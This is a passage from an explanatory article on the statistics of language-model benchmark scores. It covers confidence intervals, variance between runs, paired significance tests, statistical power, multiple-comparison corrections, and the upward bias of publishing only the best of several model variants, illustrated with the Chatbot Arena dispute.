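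Smaller leads usually survive if the models match the wrong keys about equally often. In *From Small to Large*, removing 125 medical questions with suspect keys raised every model's score by two to three points. The order of the twelve models stayed the same, except that one tie was broken. The order was fairly likely to hold, because all twelve models had missed 65 of the 125 questions. Removing a question that everyone missed raises all scores in the same proportion, so it cannot change the order.

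Label errors can change a ranking when the lead is small compared with the error rate and the models differ in how often they match the wrong answer keys. BIRD probably had both problems, which may be why its order changed so much more than ImageNet-Hard's. Testers who have saved every model's answers can check for the second problem by comparing the models on items with known errors. An unusually high rate of matching the wrong keys suggests memorization or a shared habit. Testers can also remove the disputed items and rank the models again. If a different model then comes first, the original leader's advantage depended on those items.

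## How uncertain a single benchmark score is

Even with a perfect answer key, a score depends partly on chance. A different set of similar questions would have given a somewhat different score. A second run on the same questions would too, because a language model can get a question right once and wrong the next time.

The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), which presents one of Microsoft's reasoning models, shows both effects on AIME, the US mathematics competition. Models' scores varied widely between the exams from 1983 to 2025, and most models did much worse on the 1994 and 2025 exams. The low 2025 scores may be partly due to something other than chance, since models are less likely to have seen those problems in training, but that does not explain the low 1994 scores. Scores on the 2025 problems also varied a lot between repeated runs of the same model.

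### Two sources of chance

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Miller treats the items in a benchmark as a random sample from an endless supply of similar items. The variance of the score then has two parts:

variance of the score = (Var(x) + E[σ²]) ÷ n

- *n* is the number of items.
- *x* is the model's long-run average score on one item. If the model would get an item right in 70% of attempts, *x* is 0.7 for that item.
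- Var(x) is the variance of *x* across items. It is large when the model nearly always gets some items right and nearly always gets others wrong.
- σ² is the variance of the model's score on one item from one attempt to the next, and E[σ²] is the average of σ² over all items.

Adding items reduces both parts, because *n* divides the whole sum.

Miller's assumption of an endless supply of items is a simplification. Benchmark makers choose and filter their items, so that supply can only consist of items the same process would have produced. The formula does not account for the risk that users will ask different kinds of questions.

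### The standard error and the 95% interval

When each item earns 1 or 0, the variance follows from the accuracy alone. Let *p* be the model's accuracy over the whole supply of items. A randomly chosen item earns 1 with probability *p*, which is 1 − *p* away from the average, and 0 with probability 1 − *p*, which is *p* away from the average. The variance is the average squared distance:

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

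This total already includes both of Miller's parts. Averaging over *n* independent items divides it by *n*, and the square root gives the standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the true accuracy:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

Nobody knows the true *p*, so testers use the measured score instead. For a score of 80% on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 198), or 2.8 percentage points.

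With enough items, the measured score follows a bell-shaped normal distribution around the true accuracy and falls within 1.96 standard errors of it 95% of the time. The usual 95% confidence interval is therefore the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For the GPQA-Diamond score, that is about 5.6 points either way, from 74.4% to 85.6%. The table gives the same calculation for a score of 80% on four tests:

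| Test | Items | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 7.3 points | ±14.3 points |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | 2.8 points | ±5.6 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 1.8 points | ±3.5 points |
| MMLU | 14,079 | 0.3 points | ±0.7 points |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many items. Even a narrow confidence interval can be centered on the wrong value, because wrong gold labels shift the score and the interval doesn't account for that shift.

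The short formula works only when each item is scored 1 or 0. If answers can earn partial credit, as with an F1 score for each document, the tester has to calculate the variance from the item scores themselves. Miller notes that Meta's report on its Llama 3 models used the short formula for such scores too, which tends to make the intervals too wide.

Charts often make the uncertainty look smaller than it is. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (2026), Arawjo points out that AI companies usually draw error bars of one standard error each way. Such a bar contains the true value only about 68% of the time. For the GPQA-Diamond score, it would run from 77.2% to 82.8%, half the width of the 95% interval.

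Many charts have error bars with no explanation of what they show. According to Arawjo, Scale AI's full leaderboard labels them only as a "range". Anthropic said some recent error bars came from "bootstrap sampling within problems", meaning repeated random samples of each problem's results, but gave no confidence level. If the set of problems stayed fixed, those bars leave out the uncertainty from the choice of problems. The only clearly labeled 95% intervals Arawjo came across were in a chart from METR, a nonprofit evaluator.

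### What repeating each item can reduce

A tester can also run each item several times and average the results. With *K* answers per item, the formula becomes:

variance of the score = (Var(x) + E[σ²] ÷ K) ÷ n

Repeating a benchmark run reduces only the part of the standard error that comes from the model's answers varying between runs. Suppose two models both score 80% on 198 questions. The first gets the same 80% of the questions right every time, while the second has an 80% chance of getting each question right. After one run, both scores have a standard error of 2.8 points. Averaging ten runs lowers the second model's standard error to 0.9 points, but the first model's stays at 2.8 because every run gives the same result.

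Real models fall between these extremes. Miller works through a case in which *x* is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that Var(x) is 1/12 and E[σ²] is 1/6. Two answers per item cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. Once E[σ²] ÷ K is much smaller than Var(x), it is better to add new items than to collect more answers to the same ones.

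On a multiple-choice test without step-by-step reasoning, a tester who can see the model's probabilities can remove the uncertainty that comes from randomly drawing an answer. If the model gives the correct letter a probability of 70%, the tester records 0.7 for that item instead of drawing one answer and recording 1 or 0. This does not work for reasoning models.

Setting the temperature to 0 makes the model always pick the most probable token, which mostly moves the uncertainty from one part of the formula to the other rather than reducing it. In a true-or-false version of Miller's example, the model now always gets an item right if it used to do so 60% of the time, and never if it used to do so 40% of the time. E[σ²] falls from 1/6 to 0, while Var(x) rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The total stays at 1/4, so a single run is just as uncertain as before, and repeating it can no longer reduce that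 uncertainty.

Lowering the temperature can also change the score itself. If *x* is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the expected score is 67% at the normal temperature and 75% at 0. Miller therefore advises against changing the temperature to reduce noise, unless the tester wants to study the model at that temperature.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. At a temperature of 0.8, most of the noise came from variation in the models' answers to the same question. At 0.2, most of it came from the choice of questions. The total noise was about the same at both temperatures.

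The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* notes that large models' answers can vary between runs even at temperature 0, and Bjarnason and colleagues found the same on SWE-bench Verified.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

How uncertain a score is depends on what it is supposed to measure. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes two quantities. Benchmark accuracy is the model's performance on the exact items in the test. Generalized accuracy is its performance on the wider population of similar items that could have been in the test.

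For benchmark accuracy, the items are fixed, so the only uncertainty comes from the model's varying answers. For generalized accuracy, the choice of items matters too. In Miller's symbols:

standard error of benchmark accuracy = √(E[σ²] ÷ (K × n))

standard error of generalized accuracy = √((Var(x) + E[σ²] ÷ K) ÷ n)

The table applies both formulas to 198 items with *x* spread evenly between 0 and 1:

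| Answers per item | Standard error of benchmark accuracy | Standard error of generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 points | 3.6 points |
| 4 | 1.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 10 | 0.9 points | 2.2 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.1 points |

With enough repeats, a tester can know a model's benchmark accuracy almost exactly and still be unsure of its generalized accuracy. NIST points out that two models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

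Benchmark accuracy is the right measure when only the specific items in the benchmark matter. Wang's examples are a driving theory test with published questions and a set of important open problems. Most people who read a GPQA-Diamond score want to know how well the model answers hard science questions in general, not just the 198 in the benchmark, so they need generalized accuracy and its wider interval.

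Testers often report a plain average and calculate its standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the item scores by √n. According to NIST, the resulting interval is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. To get an interval for benchmark accuracy, a tester has to use the variation between repeated answers to each item.

Keller and colleagues also tried a more elaborate method, the generalized linear mixed model. Like the item response theory that Land and Bikel used to find wrong answer keys, it relates each answer to the language model's ability and the item's difficulty. It treats the items' difficulties as draws from a common distribution, which it estimates from the data. Keller and colleagues applied it to the results of 22 leading models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual test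 based on MMLU).

On GPQA-Diamond, the estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to the plain averages, but the intervals were narrower, even compared with a simpler method that also used repeated answers. The extra precision depends on added assumptions. If question difficulties do not follow the assumed distribution, the narrower interval may be wrong, although the method offers some ways to check this.

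Mixed models also show where the variation comes from. A group of language models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one on judging whether arguments are logically valid. Their results on the table problems varied less between repeated answers to the same question, but more between questions, than their results on the logic problems. Repeating each question should therefore reduce the uncertainty more on the logic problems.

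Estimates of question difficulty can also raise doubts about a test. GPQA-Diamond's chemistry questions were especially hard for the 22 models, but the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. Models may struggle with different questions than people do, or the ratings may be poor predictors of difficulty even for people.

### When questions come in groups

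The standard error formula assumes that items are independent. Many tests break this assumption, for example by including several questions about one passage. A model that misunderstands the passage will probably get several of those questions wrong, so each extra question adds less information than a question about a new passage would.

Suppose a test has 200 questions, four on each of 50 passages, and a model scores 80%. The usual formula gives a standard error of 2.8 points. If the model always gets all four questions on a passage right or all four wrong, the test provides only 50 independent results, and the standard error is 5.7 points.

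Most cases fall somewhere in between, and Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which social scientists developed for grouped data:

clustered standard error = √(SE² + (1 ÷ n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

SE is the ordinary standard error, sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different items from the same group, and s̄ is the average score on the whole test. The sum counts every such pair in both orders. If a model tends to score above average on both items of a pair, or below average on both, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If the scores within groups are unrelated, the products roughly cancel out.

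Miller calculated both versions for Anthropic models on three tests:

| Test | How the questions are grouped | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | By passage | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | Same math problem in several languages | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | By passage | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

DROP has 9,622 questions on 588 passages. A standard error three times as large makes the test only about as precise as one with a little over 1,000 independent questions. The adjustment is much smaller for RACE-H, which is also a reading test, so a tester can't guess its size from the type of test. Miller concludes that Meta's published intervals for Llama 3 on reading tests are probably too narrow.

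Knowledge extraction has the same problem, because the facts in one document share a topic, a writing style and often an annotator. SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks come from at most 12 software projects, so the uncertainty of a score on it may also be larger than the usual formula gives.

Repeated answers to one question also form a group. If a tester runs 198 questions ten times and treats the results as 1,980 independent answers, a score of 50% appears to have a standard error of 1.1 points. In Miller's evenly spread case, the correct standard error for generalized accuracy is 2.2 points. The tester should average the ten answers to each question and then calculate the standard error from the 198 averages.

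### When the test is small

The usual interval also relies on the normal distribution, which is a poor approximation on small tests, especially when scores are close to 0% or 100%. Suppose a model gets 28 of 30 questions right, or 93.3%. The standard error is 4.6 points, so the usual 95% interval runs from 84.4% to 102.3%, which includes impossible scores above 100%. A model that got all 30 right would have a standard error of zero, even though it might get other questions wrong.

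The trouble comes from using the measured score to calculate the standard error. The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, instead includes every true accuracy that is within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the measured score. A true accuracy of 79% has a standard error of 7.4 points on 30 questions. A score of 93.3% is just under two of these away, so 79% is still barely plausible. With *z* = 1.96 for a 95% interval, the limits are:

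(p + z² ÷ 2n ± z√(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

The Wilson interval runs from about 79% to 98% for a score of 28 out of 30, and from about 89% to 100% for 30 out of 30.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested how often different intervals contain the true accuracy by simulating thousands of tests of 3, 10, 30 or 100 items with a known true accuracy. Even with 100 items, the usual 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which resample the results, also did poorly. Wilson and Bayesian intervals did well. The Bayesian intervals start by treating every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then update on the results. For a score of 28 out of 30, the Bayesian interval also runs from about 79% to 98%.

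The choice of method matters less as tests grow. For a score of 80% on 198 questions, the Wilson interval is 73.9% to 85.0%, about half a point lower at each end than the usual interval. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the usual method works on tests with thousands of items, but argue that the alternatives are just as easy to use and that nobody can say in advance how many items are enough. Small samples are more common than benchmark sizes suggest, because testers often report scores by category. FrontierMath had around 300 problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems.

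Uncertainty is even harder to estimate on small tests when the questions come in groups. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated such tests, clustered standard errors also gave intervals that were too narrow, and only a Bayesian method that accounted for the groups worked at every test size.

An F1 score isn't a simple average of item scores, so the usual formula doesn't apply directly. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method that starts from the numbers of correct outputs, wrong outputs and missed facts. In the earlier example, where a model returned 8 facts, 6 of them correct, and 10 were expected, the method gives a 95% interval from 0.37 to 0.83 around the F1 of 0.67. Even this wide interval is probably too narrow, because the method treats facts from one document as independent.

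### How much scores vary between runs

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured how much scores vary between runs by testing nine small reasoning models on mathematics tests with 20 random seeds, the starting numbers that determine a run's random choices. Scores varied between seeds by up to 15 points on the 30-question AIME 2024 and up to 13 points on the 40-question AMC 2023, the two smallest tests.

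They then evaluated more models under standard conditions, with ten runs on the small tests and three on the larger ones. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek, the results included:

| Test | Items | Average score | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 28.7% | 4.8 points |
| AMC 2023 | 40 | 71.5% | 3.9 points |
| MATH500 | 500 | 84.9% | 0.3 points |

This variation was large enough to look like progress. The developers of three models called Open-RS had trained the DeepSeek model further and reported gains of 10% to 15% on several tests. In the new evaluation, the three models scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME 2024, not significantly better than the DeepSeek model's 28.7%.

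Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on small tests. Averaging ten runs gives a much more stable score on those 30 questions, but only a slightly more precise estimate of generalized accuracy. By the usual formula, a single run at 28.7% on 30 questions has a total standard error of 8.3 points. If variation between runs contributes 4.8 points, the choice of questions must contribute about 6.7, because the squares of the two add up to the square of the total. Ten runs would reduce the total only to about 6.9 points.

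A model's score can also vary with the computer it runs on. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that one Open-RS model's score on AIME 2024 differed by up to 8 points across five computing clusters, even when they averaged over several seeds.

Scores for newer models are similarly unstable. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports scores for Qwen3-1.7B under three seeds, each averaged over eight answers per question. On HMMT25, a set of problems from a student mathematics tournament, the model scored 21.7%, 20.4% and 27.1%. Its average over four competition tests was much steadier, at 34.0%, 35.1% and 35.3%.

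Some benchmarks are more stable. *DERELAB* (2026), a reasoning benchmark that generates its own items, ran eight models on 20 separately generated sets of easy items. About 95% of the variation in scores came from consistent differences between models and between types of task, and only about 5% from the choice of set and other noise. Because each set contained new items, the experiment also captured uncertainty from the choice of items, which repeated runs on a fixed test miss. But a share as high as 95% is easy to reach when models differ greatly in ability, so it does not show that the benchmark can distinguish two models of similar ability.

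Wang criticizes evaluations that use variation between runs as their only measure of uncertainty, and cites the confidence intervals in the Terminal-Bench paper as an example. Terminal-Bench has fewer than 100 tasks, so a score of 80% has a standard error of at least 4 points for generalized accuracy, no matter how little the score varies between runs.

The spread of a few overall scores is unreliable even as a measure of run-to-run variation. Wang recommends calculating the variance of the answers to each question, averaging these variances and dividing by the number of questions. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the variance of this estimate was about 500 times smaller than that of an estimate from the five overall scores.

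Wang also analyzed more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that variation in the models' answers to the same question usually added more noise than the choice of questions. This finding is about the difference between two models' scores on the same questions, where much of the effect of question difficulty cancels out. That effect doesn't cancel out in a single model's score, so the choice of questions could still add more noise in the AIME example.

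### Getting easy questions right every time

Variation between runs also matters to users, who usually ask a question once and need that answer to be right. A score of 97% could mean that a model always fails the same 3% of questions or that it has a 3% chance of failing any question. Over four runs, the model would get 97% of the questions right every time in the first case, but only about 89% in the second.

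Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, a Google DeepMind benchmark released on November 24, 2026, measured this kind of consistency. The test has 544 easy prompts in 136 families of four related prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The researchers ran 18 models several times and calculated three main measures. The table gives the results for the top five:

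| What the model has to do | Top five models |
|---|---|
| Answer a prompt correctly in a single attempt | 96% to 98% |
| Succeed at least once on a family in four attempts | 100% |
| Succeed consistently across repeated attempts and related prompts | 80.5% to 92.4% |

The top models could therefore solve every family at least some of the time, but not reliably. Across all 18 models, the gap between the last two measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points. Most of the failures involved images, and errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Giving models more time to reason helped much less on image prompts than on text prompts.

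*An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest consistency score, 92.4%, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. With only 136 families, the 95% interval for Astra's generalized score could extend about 4.5 points either way.

The results probably overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues built each family from a starting prompt that at least one of five earlier models had failed in four attempts, and looked for failures that people would find absurd. An ordinary sample of easy questions would include many that no model gets wrong.

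## How to test whether one model beats another

When two models answer the same questions, chance in the selection of questions affects both scores in much the same way. If a test happens to contain unusually hard questions, both scores fall and the gap between them may hardly change. The gap is therefore usually less uncertain than the two separate scores suggest, but a tester needs both models' results on every question to calculate this smaller uncertainty.

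### The paired standard error

Suppose models A and B answer the same 198 questions, as many as GPQA-Diamond has:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 138 | 20 |
| A wrong | 12 | 28 |

A gets 158 questions right (79.8%) and B gets 150 (75.8%), so A leads by 4.0 points. Someone who knows only the two scores has to treat them as independent and combine their standard errors, which are 2.9 and 3.0 points:

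unpaired standard error = √(SE_A² + SE_B²) = 4.2 points

With the item results, the tester can instead subtract B's mark from A's on each question. The difference *d* is 1 on 20 questions, −1 on 12 and 0 on the other 166. Its average is the gap, 0.040, and its variance is 32/198 − 0.040², or 0.160. Then:

paired standard error = √(Var(d) ÷ n) = √(0.160 ÷ 198) = 2.8 points

The 95% interval for A's lead runs from −1.5 to 9.6 points. It includes zero, so the test does not rule out that the models are equally good, or even that B is slightly better.

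Miller gives a formula that shows where the extra precision comes from:

paired standard error = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

Here *r* is the correlation between the two models' marks. It is positive when the models tend to do badly on the same questions. In the example it is 0.54, so an unpaired comparison would need more than twice as many questions to be equally precise.

Readers of published scores rarely have the results for each question, but they can often estimate the paired standard error. Wang found that it is usually about the same as the standard error of one model's score. In the example, the standard error is 2.8 points for the gap and 2.9 for A's score. This is only a rough guide, because some pairs of models don't fit it and Wang did not adjust for questions that come in groups.

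Averaging several answers per question makes a paired comparison more precise still. Wang calculates the gap that two typical models scoring around 50% would need for significance on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems:

| Comparison | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 8 points |
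| Paired, averaged answers | 2 to 4 points |

Wang also compared two training runs on SWE-bench Verified. With one answer per task, the better run led by 1.7 paired standard errors, which is not significant. Averaging over five consecutive saved versions of each model raised the lead to 3.5 standard errors.

### McNemar's test and the meaning of p

McNemar's test, published in 1947, uses only the questions that separate the models, those that one got right and the other got wrong:

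χ² = (A alone right − B alone right)² ÷ (A alone right + B alone right) = (20 − 12)² ÷ 32 = 2.0

The result is significant at the usual 5% level if χ² is above 3.84. This formula is an approximation and gives a p-value of 0.16 here. The exact version treats the 32 questions as fair coin tosses. In 32 fair tosses, a split of 20 to 12 or more uneven, in either direction, happens about 22% of the time, so the exact p-value is 0.22.

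A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the models were equally good. It is not the probability that they are equally good, so a p of 0.22 does not mean that A has a 78% chance of being better. By convention, researchers call a gap significant if p is below 0.05, which gives a false alarm in about one of every 20 comparisons between equally good models. A p of 0.22 also doesn't show that A and B are equally good, since A's true lead could still be 9 points.

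Many readers skip the test and check whether the error bars overlap. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns that this does not answer the question. The table shows the gap that each method would require for scores like A's and B's, if the models disagreed about as often as they do in the example:

| Method | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| The two 95% intervals do not overlap | 11.6 points |
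| Unpaired test | 8.2 points |
| Paired test | 5.6 points |

A reader who accepts a difference only when the 95% intervals don't overlap will miss many real differences. AI companies often draw bars of one standard error, which can make a chance difference look real. Those bars stop overlapping at a gap of 5.9 points, where an unpaired test still gives a p-value of about 0.16.

### Permutation and bootstrap tests

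A permutation test can handle partial credit, whereas McNemar's test requires each answer to be marked right or wrong. If the models are equally good, it should not matter which mark belongs to which model. A program therefore swaps the two models' marks on about half of the items, chosen at random, and recalculates the gap between their scores. It repeats this thousands of times, and p is the share of these gaps that are at least as large as the real one. With right-or-wrong answers, the result approaches that of the exact McNemar test, since swapping identical marks changes nothing. The *evalci* software library (Chandrahas, 2026) tries every possible pattern of swaps when there are at most 12 items and a random sample of patterns when there are more.

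A bootstrap estimates an interval for the gap between two models' scores. For a 198-question test, it draws 198 questions at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so some questions appear several times and others not at all. It then calculates the gap using both models' marks on the drawn questions. After thousands of repeats, the middle 95% of the gaps form the interval.

Knowledge extraction needs such methods because F1 is not an average of item scores. Suppose a system returns both gold facts in a short document and nothing else, for an F1 of 1.0. In a longer document with 18 gold facts, it returns 18 facts, 9 of them correct, for an F1 of 0.5. The average of the two scores is 0.75, but the F1 pooled across both documents is 0.55, because the longer one contains most of the facts. The paired formula averages differences between item scores, so it does not apply to a pooled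 F1.

A bootstrap avoids the problem by recalculating F1 for each sample. It draws whole documents, adds up each system's correct, wrong and missed facts, calculates the two F1 scores and subtracts one from the other. Drawing single facts would make the interval too narrow, because facts from one document are not independent. A permutation test likewise swaps the two systems' entire outputs for a document.

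*Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) used a paired bootstrap to compare how well language models select papers for literature reviews. It resampled papers 2,000 times within each review and counted a difference as meaningful if its 95% interval excluded zero. Because the set of reviews stayed fixed, the intervals account for chance variation in which papers each review contained, but not in which reviews the dataset included.

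The choice of what to resample also matters in question answering. The GSM-Symbolic study made 50 variants of each of 100 grade-school math problems by changing names and numbers. It reported that 25 models consistently did worse on the variants, and took this as a sign that they could not really reason. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the models and resampled the 100 original problems, keeping each with all its variants, instead of treating the 5,000 variants as independent. Only 8 models showed a significant change. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, and after adjusting for this, only 4 of the 8 changes remained significant.

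This weakens the original conclusion but does not refute it. A test on 100 problems can easily miss a drop of a few points. Drops across many models are also some evidence of a real effect, but weaker evidence than the same number of independent results would be, because all the models were tested on the same problems.

Bootstrap confidence intervals are unreliable on small tests. Based on simulations, Arawjo warns against using them with fewer than 100 items, and Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals for F1 contained the true value less often than they should. An extraction test with 50 documents counts as small even if it contains thousands of facts.

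A significance test can't correct for a biased grader. If an LLM grader slightly favors one model's style, the resulting gap will be statistically significant in a large enough test. Arawjo found that, for many measures of agreement on numerical ratings, false alarms were most common when the grader agreed almost perfectly with people. One likely reason is that a consistent bias stands out more when there is little other noise. Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, which uses a sample of answers marked by people to correct both the gap and its confidence interval.

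### How many items a comparison needs

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%. For that power and a 5% significance level, Miller's formula gives the number of independent items a paired comparison needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A² ÷ K + σ_B² ÷ K) ÷ δ²

- δ is the smallest gap the tester wants to detect, so 3 points is 0.03.
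- ω² is the variance, across items, of the difference between the two models' long-run average scores.
- σ_A² and σ_B² measure how much each model's score on the same item varies between attempts.
- K is the number of answers per item from each model.

In Miller's example, ω² is 1/9 and scores do not vary between attempts. Detecting a gap of 3 points then takes about 969 items, so Miller suggests that new tests have at least 1,000. But scores do vary between attempts when models write out their reasoning. If the variances between attempts, σ_A² and σ_B², are both 1/6 and each model answers each item once, the same formula gives about 3,900 items.

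The formula also gives the smallest gap that a test of fixed size can detect. With the same variances and 198 questions, Miller calculates that this gap is 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten. Even unlimited answers per question could not lower it below about 6.6 points, because the choice of questions would still add variance.

Models A and B agree more often than the models in that calculation, so 198 questions could detect a gap of about 8 points between them. If A's true lead is 4 points, a test of this size has about a 29% chance of finding it significant. Raising that chance to 80% would take almost 800 questions. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) recommends doing this calculation before a study, starting from the smallest difference that would matter to patients.

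Low power was already a problem before today's chatbots. In 2020, many researchers compared models on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, estimated the smallest improvement over the best model that each test could detect with 80% power. They compared it with the average improvement reported in papers that announced a new best result:

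| Test | Items | Smallest detectable gap | Average reported improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.3 points | 1.7 points |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.6 points | 0.6 points |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.0 points | 0.6 points |
| RTE | 3,000 | 1.2 points | 3.9 points |
| QQP | 390,965 | 0.1 points | 0.4 points |

The WNLI, MRPC and SST-2 test sets were too small to reliably detect the improvements researchers were looking for. Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of the past comparisons they examined had enough statistical power. They had to estimate how often the models agreed, because most of the papers reported no significance test on the test set.

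Low power also exaggerates the differences that researchers find. Suppose 65% of all users prefer chatbot B to chatbot A. In a sample of 25 users, the result is significant in B's favor only if at least 18, or 72%, prefer B. This happens about 30% of the time, and every such result overstates B's true advantage. If researchers publish only significant results, the published gaps will be too large on average.

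### Comparing many models

Comparing every pair among nine models takes 36 tests. If the models were all equally good and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95³⁶, or 84%. The tests are not independent, because each model appears in eight pairs, so the real chance is lower but still far above 5%.

The Holm correction keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less. It sorts the 36 p-values from smallest to largest, then multiplies the smallest by 36, the next by 35, and so on. No adjusted value may be lower than the one before it. A gap remains significant if its adjusted value is below 0.05.

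Chandrahas applied this correction to the MMLU scores of nine models, as listed in Meta's report on Llama 3. Three of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking were not significant:

- Claude 3.5 Sonnet led GPT-4o by 0.8 points.
- Llama 3 70B led Nemotron-4 340B by 1.0 points.
- GPT-3.5 Turbo led Llama 3 8B by 1.3 points.

Each of these gaps had an adjusted p-value of 0.065, just above the significance threshold. Before correction, an ordinary unpaired calculation gives p-values of about 0.02 to 0.03, so the conclusion depends on the correction. Chandrahas also had to use an unpaired test because the results for individual questions are not public. A paired test would probably have found more of the gaps significant, so three is best read as an upper limit on the number that are not. Chandrahas also could not check whether all nine models had been tested in the same way.

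Counting wins across several benchmarks doesn't reliably show which model is better, because some wins may be due to chance. Miller illustrates this with two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Dreadnought wins on two tests, by 3.1 and 2.7 points, and Galleon wins on one, by 2.5 points. Only Galleon's lead is significant, because that test has 5,000 questions. Miller concludes that a careful analyst would tend to reject the claim that Dreadnought is better overall. But Dreadnought's two leads are each about 1.5 standard errors and would be significant if combined (p ≈ 0.03), so the lack of significance on each test alone is a poor reason to ignore them.

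### Choosing the best of several variants

A developer often has several versions of a model and publishes the score of the best one. Even if all the versions are equally good, some will score too high by luck, and the developer will tend to pick one of those. With independent errors, the highest score is too high by the following amounts on average:

| Equally good variants | Average excess of the best score |
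|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 standard errors |
| 10 | 1.5 standard errors |
| 50 | 2.2 standard errors |

If ten variants each have a true accuracy of 80% and are tested on 198 questions, the highest score exceeds 80% by about 4.4 points on average. The excess is smaller if the variants answer the same questions, because an easy set raises all their scores together and doesn't widen the gaps between them. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the excess falls to about 3.1 points.

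In 2025 this effect caused a dispute over Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on it shortly before releasing Llama 4. Developers could withhold the scores of variants they did not release. Singh and colleagues argued that this gave an unfair advantage to a few companies that tested heavily in private. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which also enters models on the leaderboard.

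They estimated the advantage with a simulation, but their paper reports the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the simulation just drew scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen. Arena's own simulation gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. On the leaderboard's scale, an 11-point lead means winning about 51.6% of votes against the other model. Arena added that the gain fades as new users vote on the released model.

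Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, also separates luck from real differences between variants. If one version is better, choosing it is legitimate, and helping developers find it is one purpose of a benchmark. Only the gain that comes from luck makes the published score misleading. Singh and colleagues' simulation combined both kinds of gain, so its results overstate the bias.

Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of one model on the real leaderboard. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena objected that the confidence intervals overlapped and that the difference was ordinary noise. That is a good reason not to treat the copies as different, but it does not answer the complaint about selection, because a developer who could publish only the higher score would have gained four places from the noise. The intervals extended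 about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11 points. With that error, the best of ten identical copies would score about 16 points too high on average.

Arena promised to label a model's score "provisional" if its developer tested more than 10 models in parallel before release. The label stays until the released model has received 2,000 new votes. This is a sensible remedy because those votes played no part in choosing the model. A fixed benchmark has no new votes, so a score inflated by choosing the best variant stays inflated until someone tests that variant on different questions.

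### How often researchers test their comparisons

In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks. The researchers started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, mostly published between 2018 and 2024, and searched the titles and abstracts for keywords. A language model screened the 2,189 matches, and the experts made the final selection from the remaining 522.

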